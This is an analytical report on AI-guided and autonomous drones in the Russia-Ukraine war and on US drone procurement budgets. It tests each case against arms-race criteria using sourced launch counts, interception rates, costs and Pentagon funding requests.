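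Even a modest improvement in the hit rate would cover the cost of the guidance module. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs around $50 to $100. Vyriy's drone with the module included was listed at 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448, in September 2025, and the company said that guidance had added roughly 10 percent to the cost, so the drone would cost about $407 without it. Each hit would then cost about $3,300 with unguided drones that hit 12.5 percent of the time, compared with $600 with guided drones that hit 75 percent of the time. For the skilled pilot, the cost per hit would fall from about $1,000 to $560. These estimates are rough because they combine a manufacturer's prices with hit rates reported by interviewees, but they suggest that Ukraine would want the module whether or not Russia had anything similar.

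In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The share has probably risen since Vyriy began fitting guidance as standard. In April 2026, another drone with TFL-1 received the official approval that allows large-scale state purchases, according to *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026).

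Total drone purchases have also soared. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October 2026 that its procurement agency had so far ordered 5.5 times as many drones as by the same point a year earlier, and that deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). A 3.7-fold rise is an increase of 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the article's title. These totals include drones with and without guidance. If the number of AI-guided drones had grown only as fast as the total, they would still make up around one in two hundred.

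Russia has also put guidance into large numbers of cheap drones. It reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. A Lancet costs an estimated $50,000. The Molniya started at about $300, and a scouting version with better optics and a satellite link costs up to $5,000.

### Claims of full autonomy

Several reports describe drones that choose their own targets. The longest-running case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets on its own, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Investigators who took apart captured V2Us found a camera and an American-made Nvidia computer powerful enough to run such software. But Calibre Defence cautioned that whether the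 claim is true depends on how well the Russians had trained their models.

Operators of the early V2U could also take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile network, UNITED24 Media reported, and wrecks from June and July 2025 contained modems. CSIS found that wrecks from October and November had no modems or other means of outside communication, so a person could not have piloted the later version remotely.

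The lack of a modem doesn't prove that a drone picks its own target, because a drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch doesn't need one either. The case that V2Us choose their targets rests on Ukrainian analysis of their software and on how they behave. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after coming across a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If the report is accurate, this would be strong evidence of autonomy, except that V2Us recovered in the next two months still had modems, so a person could have been involved. CSIS writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right.

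The evidence that V2Us cooperate as a swarm is weaker. Observers have seen them flying in groups of up to about seven with different markings on their wings. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise each other by these markings, but calls this an inference.

The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone was one of about six Molniyas, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian experts found Nvidia computers inside them. The computer from the drone that hit the gas station was unencrypted, so the experts could read its stored terrain images and code, which they said showed the types of target it had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator sent the drone to the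 gas station, where it selected a target itself, perhaps the propane tanks.

The missing antennas and the radio silence show that nobody was steering at the end. The important evidence that the drone selected its own target is the code, and Ukrainian officials are the source for it. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people did not appear in the article. If the officials are right, the drone selected its own target in a place a person had chosen. That fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even though the drone's choice was limited. The officials also said that Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

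Ukraine has made similar claims about its own weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no link to any operator had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut two years earlier. He said people then flew other drones to the site and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that his word is the only evidence. It adds that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, yet Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, so the rules evidently allow experiments.

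The evidence is weaker still for the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of about 200 kilometres. The Straits Times opinion piece *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) claimed that Ukraine had used fully AI-powered Hornets in June to hit targets around Mariupol "without human intervention", but offered no evidence of how the drones had chosen the targets. Accounts from closer to the fighting describe a larger human role. LB.ua's *На відстані 160 км жоден окупант не зможе почуватися в безпеці* (2026) reports that in May the Azov corps credited its pilots with controlling the supply route to Crimea. *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia* (Korshak, 2026) describes a campaign in which scouting aircraft find fuel stores and rail traffic and pass the targets to strike units.

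Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, also dismissed the idea that the Hornet has "smart AI", saying it runs preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He has an obvious interest in belittling an enemy's weapon, and his description still allows for considerable autonomy, since a drone that recognises objects by a fixed program could be set to attack them. The Hornet probably recognises objects and may finish attacks on its own. It is not known whether it has ever chosen a target without a person picking it.

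Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, according to 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) in September. That equals the batch of AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024.

### The five tests on the Ukrainian front

Ukraine and Russia meet the rivalry test because they are at war. The drones are military, even though they contain many parts designed for civilian use. More than half of the AI-related components in Russian drones that CSIS examined came from firms headquartered in the United States.

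Drones easily meet the growth test for an arms race, and AI guidance probably does too. In wartime, their growth should be compared with that of the rest of the war effort, but the available figures are too limited for that. At its summer pace, the Hornet alone would reach 40,000 launches a year, four times the number of AI-enhanced drones purchased in 2024. But deliveries of all Ukrainian drones rose almost as steeply within a single year, so although AI guidance is spreading, it is unclear whether it is spreading faster than drones overall.

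This case best fits the pattern of an arms race in how each side responded to the other. Russian jamming made Ukraine look for drones that could finish an attack without a link. Ukrainian jamming also seems to have changed Russian drones. Ukrainian military intelligence noticed that the V2U had only one GPS module and concluded that Russia had probably given up on satellite navigation because of the jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*. Fedorov named the Lancet as the Russian drone Ukraine would match. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because the Russians can copy captured hardware within weeks, and a pilot has to enter a PIN before VGI-9 will lock onto a target.

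Some Russian and Ukrainian advances that look like responses to each other were developed in parallel. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian expert reported a Russian swarm of six drones, probably V2Us. Eight days later a Ukrainian start-up announced the first autonomous missions of a "mother drone" that carries two smaller attack drones. Eight days is too short to design a weapon, so the two projects must have been under way at the same time. Both countries also build on the same open-source vision software and cheap commercial chips, and would have made some of the same progress without watching each other.

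Most of these responses were to jamming, not to the other side's AI. When machine vision fell short of expectations in 2024 and early 2025, both armies put more effort into fibre-optic cable, which uses no AI. They were competing to get drones to their targets by any means that worked. The clearest case of one side's AI prompting the other's is the Ukrainian promise to match the Lancet, which was a single public statement by a minister.

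External motive is also mixed with other motives. The Ukrainian officers and manufacturers whom CSIS interviewed wanted machines to replace soldiers because Russia has far more people, so they were responding to the size of Russia's army rather than to its drones. They also mentioned market competition and China's ban on selling Ukraine key drone components. Russia's drone plans are partly industrial policy, with a target of 130,000 larger drones a year by 2030 and a wish to replace foreign parts. In wartime, the need to respond to the enemy still outweighs these other motives on both sides, though that would be harder to establish in peacetime.

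### Arms race or wartime adaptation?

One objection to calling this an arms race is that armies at war always adapt to each other, so the label adds nothing. Huntington's definition excludes this case because he limited arms races to peacetime. CSIS attributes Russia's use of AI in drones to "the pressures of wartime adaptation". Neither side seems to be stockpiling drones to impress or deter the other. They build drones to use them, and most are gone within a short time.

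Reciprocity is the hardest test of an arms race to pass, and hardly any other case passes it so openly. Historians needed confidential papers to show that Churchill was responding to German naval plans. In Ukraine, each side can examine the other's new weapons after they crash, and experts can publish photographs of the components within weeks. Gray's definition of an arms race doesn't require peace, only adversaries who improve their arms quickly while paying attention to each other. The term therefore seems to fit the jammers, cables and cameras that each side introduced because of the other.

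The reply is right about reciprocity, but its evidence is limited. Captured wreckage shows what changed and roughly when, but seldom why. The V2U's makers may have removed its modem because of jamming, because the Ukrainian SIM card was discovered, or because they had planned to from the start. Almost all analysis of Russian drones also comes from Ukraine, which has reason to make them sound formidable when it asks for money and weapons. The dated sequence of jamming, machine vision and fibre-optic cable depends little on any one of these claims, and it is enough to call the exchange an arms race in the biologists' sense, though the race is over control of drones and AI is one of several ways to keep it.

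Whether it is also an arms race in the traditional sense depends on what happens when the fighting stops. If Russia and Ukraine are only adapting to battlefield conditions, the pace should slow, because nobody will be jamming thousands of drones a day or need a replacement by next month. If they instead keep buying self-guiding drones at wartime speed, each citing the other's stock as the reason, the objection that this is only adaptation will be much weaker.

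## Russia's attack drones and Ukraine's interceptor drones

Drones are easier to count far behind the front, where Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with long-range models. It mainly uses the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran, largely at the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan. Ukraine's cheapest defense is the interceptor drone, a small aircraft built to destroy other drones in flight.

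### Launches and interceptions, month by month

The longest series comes from a monthly newsletter, the *Ukraine Air War Monitor*. Its review of 2025, published with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, counted about 56,700 Russian air attacks, up from 13,300 in 2024. Long-range drones made up 96 percent of the 2025 total.

The sources for monthly figures count differently. The newsletter includes decoys, foam-and-plywood drones that Russia sends to exhaust the defenders. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* put decoys at about 40 percent of the drones launched in October 2025. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) covers only the Shahed family, and Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) counts night-time attacks. Interception rates also appear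 in Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) and Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch Sep 3-7 2026* (2026).

Jet-powered Gerans arrived in large numbers in the summer of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) gives figures for June and July. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports the September figure, from a speech by President Volodymyr Zelensky on the 26th.

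| Month | Drones launched | Of which jets | Interception rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | almost 6,300 | – | – | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| October 2025 | about 5,300 | – | 80% | Kyiv Dialogue; Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| November 2025 | 5,444 | – | – | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | – | – | 80.2% | Kossov |
| March 2026 | – | – | 90% | Kossov |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | – | 91.5% | Welsch |
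| June 2026 | 5,744 | about 350 | 90.1% | Kyiv Dialogue; Harasym and colleagues |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | about 1,500 | 87% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation; Harasym and colleagues; Conflict Intelligence Team |
| August 2026 | – | – | 83% | Conflict Intelligence Team |
| September 2026 | – | over 2,730 | 55% (jets only) | Fratsyvir |
| October 2026 | 6,473 (no decoys) | about 3,900 | 75% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
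| November 2026 | 6,421 (night only) | about 2,800 | 82% | Owl Insight |

The number of jets in October is calculated from the percentages of drones destroyed. Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 drones, or 75.1 percent, and reported destroying 66 percent of the jets and 89 percent of the propeller drones. If *j* is the jets' share of all the drones, then 0.66*j* + 0.89(1 − *j*) = 0.751, which makes *j* about 0.6.

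Some published figures for the jets are inconsistent. Ukraine's prime minister projected up to 6,500 jets for November, a twelvefold rise from about 530 in August, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*. But the August figure is hard to reconcile with 1,500 in July, so the twelvefold rise is doubtful. The projection also looks too high. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and 255 got through, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. That implies about 1,100 launches in the week, or fewer than 5,000 a month.

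Production figures are even rougher. Breaking Defense (2026) put Russian output of one-way attack drones at over 6,000 a month in August, and Defence24's *Race for the skies* put output of the two newest jets, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, at about 3,000. Quwa (2026) reports that jet production overtook propeller production in August. But Quwa's figures for propeller launches closely match the newsletter's totals for all long-range drones, so they probably include jets and decoys.

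### Growth, and what the totals hide

Russian air attacks rose by about 326 percent from 2024 to 2025, far above Wallace's 10 percent threshold for abnormal growth.

How much Russia's drone launches grew in 2026 depends on which months are compared and whether decoys are counted. Russia launched 23 percent fewer drones in July 2026 than in July 2025, but 18 percent more in November 2026 than in November 2025. The real November increase was probably larger, because the 2026 count leaves out daytime attacks. Including decoys also hides some of the growth. Without them, Russia launched about 3,200 drones in October 2025, and it launched roughly twice as many Shaheds, 6,473, in October 2026.

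Russia escalated its air attacks in 2025 mainly with drones, but by mid-2026 its missile launches were growing faster than its drone launches. It fired an average of 184 cruise and ballistic missiles a month from January to May 2026, up from 109 in the same months of 2025, according to Welsch. In July 2026 it fired 376, the highest monthly total since 2022, by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's count.

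Launch totals also don't reflect the higher cost of better drones. Suppose a jet-powered drone costs three times as much as a propeller drone. If Russia launched only propeller drones and then replaced half of them with jet-powered ones, its spending would double for the same number of launches. Russian spending may therefore have passed Wallace's threshold in months when launches fell.

Ukraine's output of interceptors is much harder to track. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production* (2026) reports record production at the start of the year. Harasym and colleagues report that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Ukraine also bought 8,000 of one model, the Octopus-100, according to Welsch. These figures suggest rapid growth from a small base, but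 sorties, kills and orders don't show how many interceptors Ukraine produced over time.

The results are better documented. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) says that Ukrainian forces had hit more than 35,000 Shahed-type drones by late October, and that each hit was recorded on video and checked by a government technology body. That total includes kills by guns, missiles and aircraft. The checks should catch some double counting, but they are not independent because the government is checking its own side's claims.

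Ukraine's long-range attacks have grown too. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) calculated from defence ministry reports that Russia shot down 118 Ukrainian drones a day at the start of 2026 and 537 a day in November, an increase of 355 percent. These are Russian claims about drones shot down, so better Russian defences or exaggeration could account for part of the rise. Multiplying the increase by Russia's 18 percent, as Wallace would, gives a score above 6,000, compared with 100 for two countries at his threshold. This score is mostly evidence that his index, which was made for peacetime budgets, fits a war poorly.

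### How each side changed its drones

The basic Geran-2 flies at 150 to 180 kilometres per hour. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukraine built a network to intercept it. The network finds and tracks the drone with radar, cameras, and microphones that recognise the sound of its piston engine. An operator then launches an electric quadcopter towards the drone, and an onboard computer with some machine vision steers the quadcopter to the target in the last stage of the flight. This automatic guidance made interceptions much more effective and required less skill from operators.

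Russia received its first jet-powered Geran, the Geran-3, in early 2025. It was essentially a Geran-2 with a small Chinese turbojet that roughly doubled its speed but reduced its range and warhead. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 exceed 400 kilometres per hour. Jets can also fly at altitudes of four to seven kilometres, out of reach of some of the mobile gun crews that had been very effective against older Shaheds, according to Advance.hr's *Ruski plan za novu generaciju udarnih dronova* (2026). Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that a faster drone can cut those crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

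Ukraine's Sting interceptor had brought down Geran-3s by late 2025, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, and C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) described faster models emerging in March. But Ukraine had too few of them when the jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers. Defence24 estimates that interceptor drones stopped only about 10 percent of the jet-powered drones in August. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's military and political leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

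Ukraine had four faster interceptors in field tests by late August, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. In September, a new version of the Sting was moving towards mass production. Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones, across all weapons, rose from 55 percent in September to 66 percent in October and 77 percent in the last full week of November. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent or more, according to Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

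Russia launched more jets over the same months, which cancelled out much of the improvement. The number getting through hardly changed, although both sides put far more effort into the contest. About 1,200 got through by 26 September, about 1,300 in October, and about 1,100 a month at the late-November pace.

### Did the interceptors bring on the jets?

Meduza attributes Russia's jet-powered drones to the success of Ukraine's air defences, which it says had made the older Gerans ineffective. The dates only partly support this as a case of reciprocity, because Russia had the Geran-3, its first jet-powered Geran, in early 2025, before Ukraine's interceptor drones came into wide use that autumn. The Geran-3 may have been a response to guns, jamming and missiles, since Ukraine stopped 98 percent of long-range drones in February 2025. It may also have been ordinary modernisation.

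The timing of the mass launches better fits the idea that Russia turned to jet drones in response to interceptors. Interception rose from about 80 percent in December 2025 to 91.5 percent in May 2026, and Russia launched many more jets in June and July. Russia can't have set up a production line in a few weeks, so it must have begun preparing before the May peak, perhaps over the winter as the interceptors became effective. Outsiders can't date that decision without Russian documents. Meduza cautions that most details of the new drones come from Ukrainian intelligence, although photographs of wreckage and engines support the general picture.

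Russia also changed how it used its older drones. Total launches fell in June and July as the number of jets rose. Kyiv Dialogue thinks June's fall was probably due to Russia sending long-range drones to the front, where they are harder to intercept. Such a move would be good evidence that Russia was responding to Ukraine's defences. Ukrainian strikes on Russian suppliers may also have contributed, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation had already suggested them as an explanation for low launch figures early in 2026.

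Ukraine's side of the exchange is easier to establish. Zelensky said in September that Ukraine was scaling up interceptors to counter the jet-powered drones, and the faster models have little other use. According to Drapatyi, the existing interceptors could already stop 95 to 100 percent of propeller drones, depending on the weather.

### The price of stopping a drone

A Sting costs about $2,500, according to Just Security, and a Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, or roughly 1,200 times as much. Patriots are also in short supply. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. The price comparison somewhat overstates the Sting's advantage, because Ukraine needs Patriots mainly to stop ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones can't catch.

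A Geran-2 probably costs tens of thousands of dollars, so Ukraine can miss with several Stings and still spend less than Russia spent on the drone. Decoys reduce this cost advantage. If a third of the drones in an attack are decoys, as C4ISRNET reported in March, and Ukraine sends one Sting after every drone, it uses 1.5 Stings, or $3,750, for each real attack drone. That figure excludes the cost of sensors, crews and interceptors that miss.

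The jet drones raised costs for both sides. They cost several times as much as the old Gerans, by estimates Meduza cites, so Russia gave up its main advantage, low cost. Ukraine has had to use more expensive defences. F-16 fighters bring down 40 percent of all the jet drones, Drapatyi said, and the air-to-air missiles they fire are in short supply. The analyst Justin Bronk told Breaking Defense that these missions were wearing out the aircraft faster than Ukraine could sustain.

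Any judgement of the defence should consider what it protects as well as the relative prices of interceptors and drones. A $2,500 interceptor that saves a power station in December is worth its price whatever the drone cost, and a very expensive missile may be too. Price matters mainly because it limits how many drones Ukraine can stop each night.

### Russia's programme and its suppliers

Russia's plans for drones go beyond the war. A national project for uncrewed aircraft began in 2024 with announced funding of about 696 billion roubles through 2030, roughly $7 billion to $9 billion at the exchange rates of the time. Its stated aim is to build a domestic industry that relies less on imports. The defence ministry has had a department for AI since 2022. A ten-year armament programme due to start in 2027 includes uncrewed systems and AI among its priorities, along with nuclear forces and air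 defence, but most of its contents are secret.

In June 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was forming Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of the military. Ukraine had announced a branch with the same name sixteen months earlier. The timing suggests that Russia was copying Ukraine, at least in how it organised its drone units, though both armies had already depended on drones for years.

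Zelensky, citing internal Russian documents, said in September 2026 that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Advance.hr pointed out that Ukraine hadn't published the documents and Moscow hadn't confirmed the claim. At August's rate, Russia would build about 36,000 of its newest jet-powered drones in a year, and $12 billion would come to about $333,000 for each. That seems high next to an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet, a much smaller weapon. Either Russia plans far higher output, or the loitering munitions take up much of the money, or the $12 billion figure is wrong. Even if the true figure is half that, one year of war orders would cost about as much as the whole national project.

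There is less sign of a build-up aimed at NATO. Russia was producing over 6,000 one-way attack drones a month in August and launched 6,473 Shaheds in October, so it seems to be using nearly everything it makes. But it could keep the factories after the war, and its drones already cross NATO's borders. Welsch reports that a Geran-2 hit a residential building in Galați, Romania, on 29 May 2026 and injured two people. Exports may be another motive, since the state arms group Rostec showed a drone called the Dan-T at an Egyptian air show that September.

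Russia's drone programme depends heavily on China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Welsch estimates that around 90 percent of the sanctioned technology reaching Russia comes from China, and says it includes antennas that resist jamming. Harasym and colleagues report that a Chinese state-owned company also sent Russia 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre.

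Western parts matter most for onboard computing, and many of them are American. The Lancet, for example, carries Nvidia modules. American chips can reach Russia through Chinese traders. North Korea has also agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to Alabuga. For now, the war has made Russia's drone industry more dependent on China, although Russia may want it to be self-sufficient.

### How the lessons spread

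Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars like this one speed the development and spread of military AI, and that this feeds arms racing between great powers in ways that make a war between them more likely. They call such wars non-great-power conflicts, a category that includes a great power's war against a smaller state.

They consider the evidence for the first step strong. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and development cycles have shrunk from years to months. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons and help each other evade sanctions. Lessons from the use of Iranian Shahed drones in Ukraine have gone into weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

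Ukraine is also sharing what it has learned. By late September it had signed eleven drone agreements with other countries, most recently with Finland. In November a German-Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Russian jet drone for the first time, according to Euronews' *Deutsch-ukrainische Abfangdrohne schießt russische Jet-Drohne ab* (2026).

Not all drone use elsewhere comes from this war. Kempkey and colleagues note that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, well before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion for training. They add that such groups have so far gained human skill from the war, not AI.

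The second step is much weaker. The paper breaks the risk into three factors:

risk of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 would mean that smaller wars don't change the risk, and 1.2 would mean that they raise it by a fifth. The paper finds it "somewhat likely" that, as AI advances, testing it in such wars would increase this number, but doesn't estimate by how much.

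Three mechanisms could raise the risk of war. Leaders who think AI favours the attacker may want to strike first. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis. And arms races have been most dangerous between established rivals, as the United States and China are. But the paper notes that cheap drones have made losses in massed armoured attacks ruinously high in Ukraine, which favours the defender and may be stabilising. It also discusses Scharre's objection that the competition may not be an arms race at all, and adds that arms races don't reliably lead to war. It calls the resulting rise in risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

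That caution is right, and the link between the two steps may be weaker than they allow. Their evidence that other armed forces moved money into autonomous systems because of Ukraine is one think-tank commentary, and they concede that much of this spending may have little to do with any particular war. To show reciprocity between great powers, they would need evidence that one power changed its procurement decisions after a rival drew a lesson from Ukraine, because a general rise in drone budgets could have other causes.

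### The five tests in the air war

A war fought with attack drones clearly meets the tests of rivalry and military object. Russia's attack drone force also grew at a clearly abnormal rate in 2025. In 2026 its gains came more from speed and altitude than from numbers, which still fits Gray's definition. Ukraine's interceptors probably pass the growth test too, though the evidence is weaker.

The case for reciprocity is stronger here than at the front, because the figures show each side's change taking effect. Interception rates rose as Ukraine fielded interceptor drones and fell as Russia switched to jet drones. The rate for jet drones then rose again after Ukraine turned to faster interceptors. Both governments have reasons to distort their numbers, but Ukraine is unlikely to have made up figures that showed its own defences failing over a summer. One colonel told Euromaidan Press that jet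 drones were an "evolution", since Soviet forces flew them in the 1970s. The engine technology is old, but building thousands of jet drones can still be a new response.

Ukraine clearly has an external motive for building interceptors, because Russian drones keep coming. Russia's motives are more mixed. It builds jet-powered drones because of the war, but its national project also serves an industrial policy that Moscow would probably want anyway.

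Calling this an AI arms race is harder to justify. Russia's main advance was a jet engine. The clearest use of AI is the software that steers Ukraine's interceptors in the last stage of flight, and Ukraine had that before the jet drones arrived in large numbers. Faster targets give Ukraine a reason to automate more, much as Scharre expected of a race in speed. So far, though, its documented responses are faster interceptors and more fighter sorties, and there is little evidence that the jet drones have led it to hand more decisions to machines.

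## American purchases of autonomous weapons

Ukraine and Russia build drones to replace the ones they use against each other every day. The United States has had far more choice about what to buy, so its purchases are better evidence of whether rivalry can start a drone build-up in peacetime. Its main programme, Replicator, began as a response to China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap drones and uncrewed boats within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people.

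### From Replicator to DAWG

Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. Press reports at the time put deliveries in the hundreds, and that September the Wall Street Journal reported a string of test failures, according to DroneXL. Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* lists several causes. Many of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The drones Replicator chose had technical faults, were slow and expensive to build, and connected poorly with the military's command systems. Nobody bought software that could run a large swarm of different drones. The programme also had no budget line of its own, so officials repeatedly had to move money from elsewhere, and Congress pushed back. These problems were mostly inside the Pentagon, which fits Scharre's view that bureaucracy and slow purchasing hold back American adoption.

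The Trump administration tried to speed up the adoption of drones with two orders in mid-2025. President Trump's executive order of June, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", was largely industrial policy. It eased rules for commercial drone flights, favored American manufacturers and helped exporters. A month later Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent the armed forces a memo that let colonels and navy captains approve purchases of small drones and reclassified those drones as consumables, much like ammunition. He also wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of fiscal 2026, starting with units in the Indo-Pacific. He justified the hurry partly by pointing to the millions of cheap drones that America's adversaries build each year.

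The Pentagon then divided the work by type of drone. A programme called Drone Dominance buys small first-person-view drones, and deliveries had begun by June 2026. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed Replicator in late 2025, leads on larger one-way attack drones, as a senator explained at a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). DAWG sits under Special Operations Command and also tests software for controlling many drones at once. The Pentagon has picked the company Shield AI to install its AI pilot, Hivemind, on LUCAS, an American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed.

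### A budget 240 times as large

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended in September. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the increase would apparently be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

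Most of that ratio reflects a change in what the office's budget covers. In 2026 DAWG was a small group that tested other people's drones. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 request brought together $53.6 billion "for all unmanned efforts", including purchases, operations, training and maintenance. If DAWG takes over paying for drone boats from the navy, for example, its budget grows even if the military buys no more boats than before.

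A fairer comparison uses the Pentagon's requests for all such systems in both years, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. For 2027, it requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack), and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed fighter aircraft.

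- Autonomous systems alone: 53.6 / 13.4 = 4.0
- Everything together: (53.6 + 21) / (13.4 + 3.1) = 74.6 / 16.5 ≈ 4.5

The like-for-like increase is therefore between fourfold and fivefold. This range is approximate because the $21 billion includes munitions that the 2026 figures may have left out. A law firm's tally of every drone and counter-drone budget line, published in Inside Government Contracts, came to a similar total of about $74 billion.

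The Pentagon has also not gathered all its programmes under one office. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, lists several large uncrewed programmes that still have their own budget lines, such as the Reaper attack drone and the MQ-25 refuelling drone. Their 2027 requests add up to about $5.8 billion for aircraft and $1.0 billion for vessels. If the Pentagon's 2027 total left all of these out and its 2026 total included them, the true ratio between the two years would be 4.9.

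| Fiscal year | Replicator or DAWG, requested | DAWG, received | All drones and counter-drone systems, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | – | – |
| 2026 | – | $0.23 billion | $16.5 billion |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | no full-year budget by early December 2026 | $74.6 billion |

The 242-fold figure compares money requested for one year with money received for another. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion, though it could do so in two, according to Task & Purpose. Spread evenly over five years, the request is about $10.7 billion a year, less than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026. Over two years, it is $26.8 billion a year, twice the 2026 request. The Pentagon planned to spend more in the early years and less later, so the actual pace would probably have been between these two rates.

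DAWG's actual spending is harder to find out, because Pentagon officials have said little about its work. The closest guide is the one-time defence money that Congress passed in the summer of 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it through contracts or similar agreements, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. DAWG would have had a harder time, because it lacked the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit $54.6 billion within a year, as Defense One pointed out.

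### The bet on a separate bill

Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the Pentagon's regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in a proposed $350 billion reconciliation bill, which Republicans could have passed without Democratic votes because such budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, told reporters that reconciliation money stays available for longer, which suits technology that changes quickly, and that it suits a "one time plus up", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. A government preparing for a long race with China would normally want such money every year, but the Pentagon may have thought a party-line bill was the easiest way to get it.

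By June 2026, two senior Republican appropriators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, doubted that the Senate would pass the plan. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to protect spending on cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for drones and robots (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

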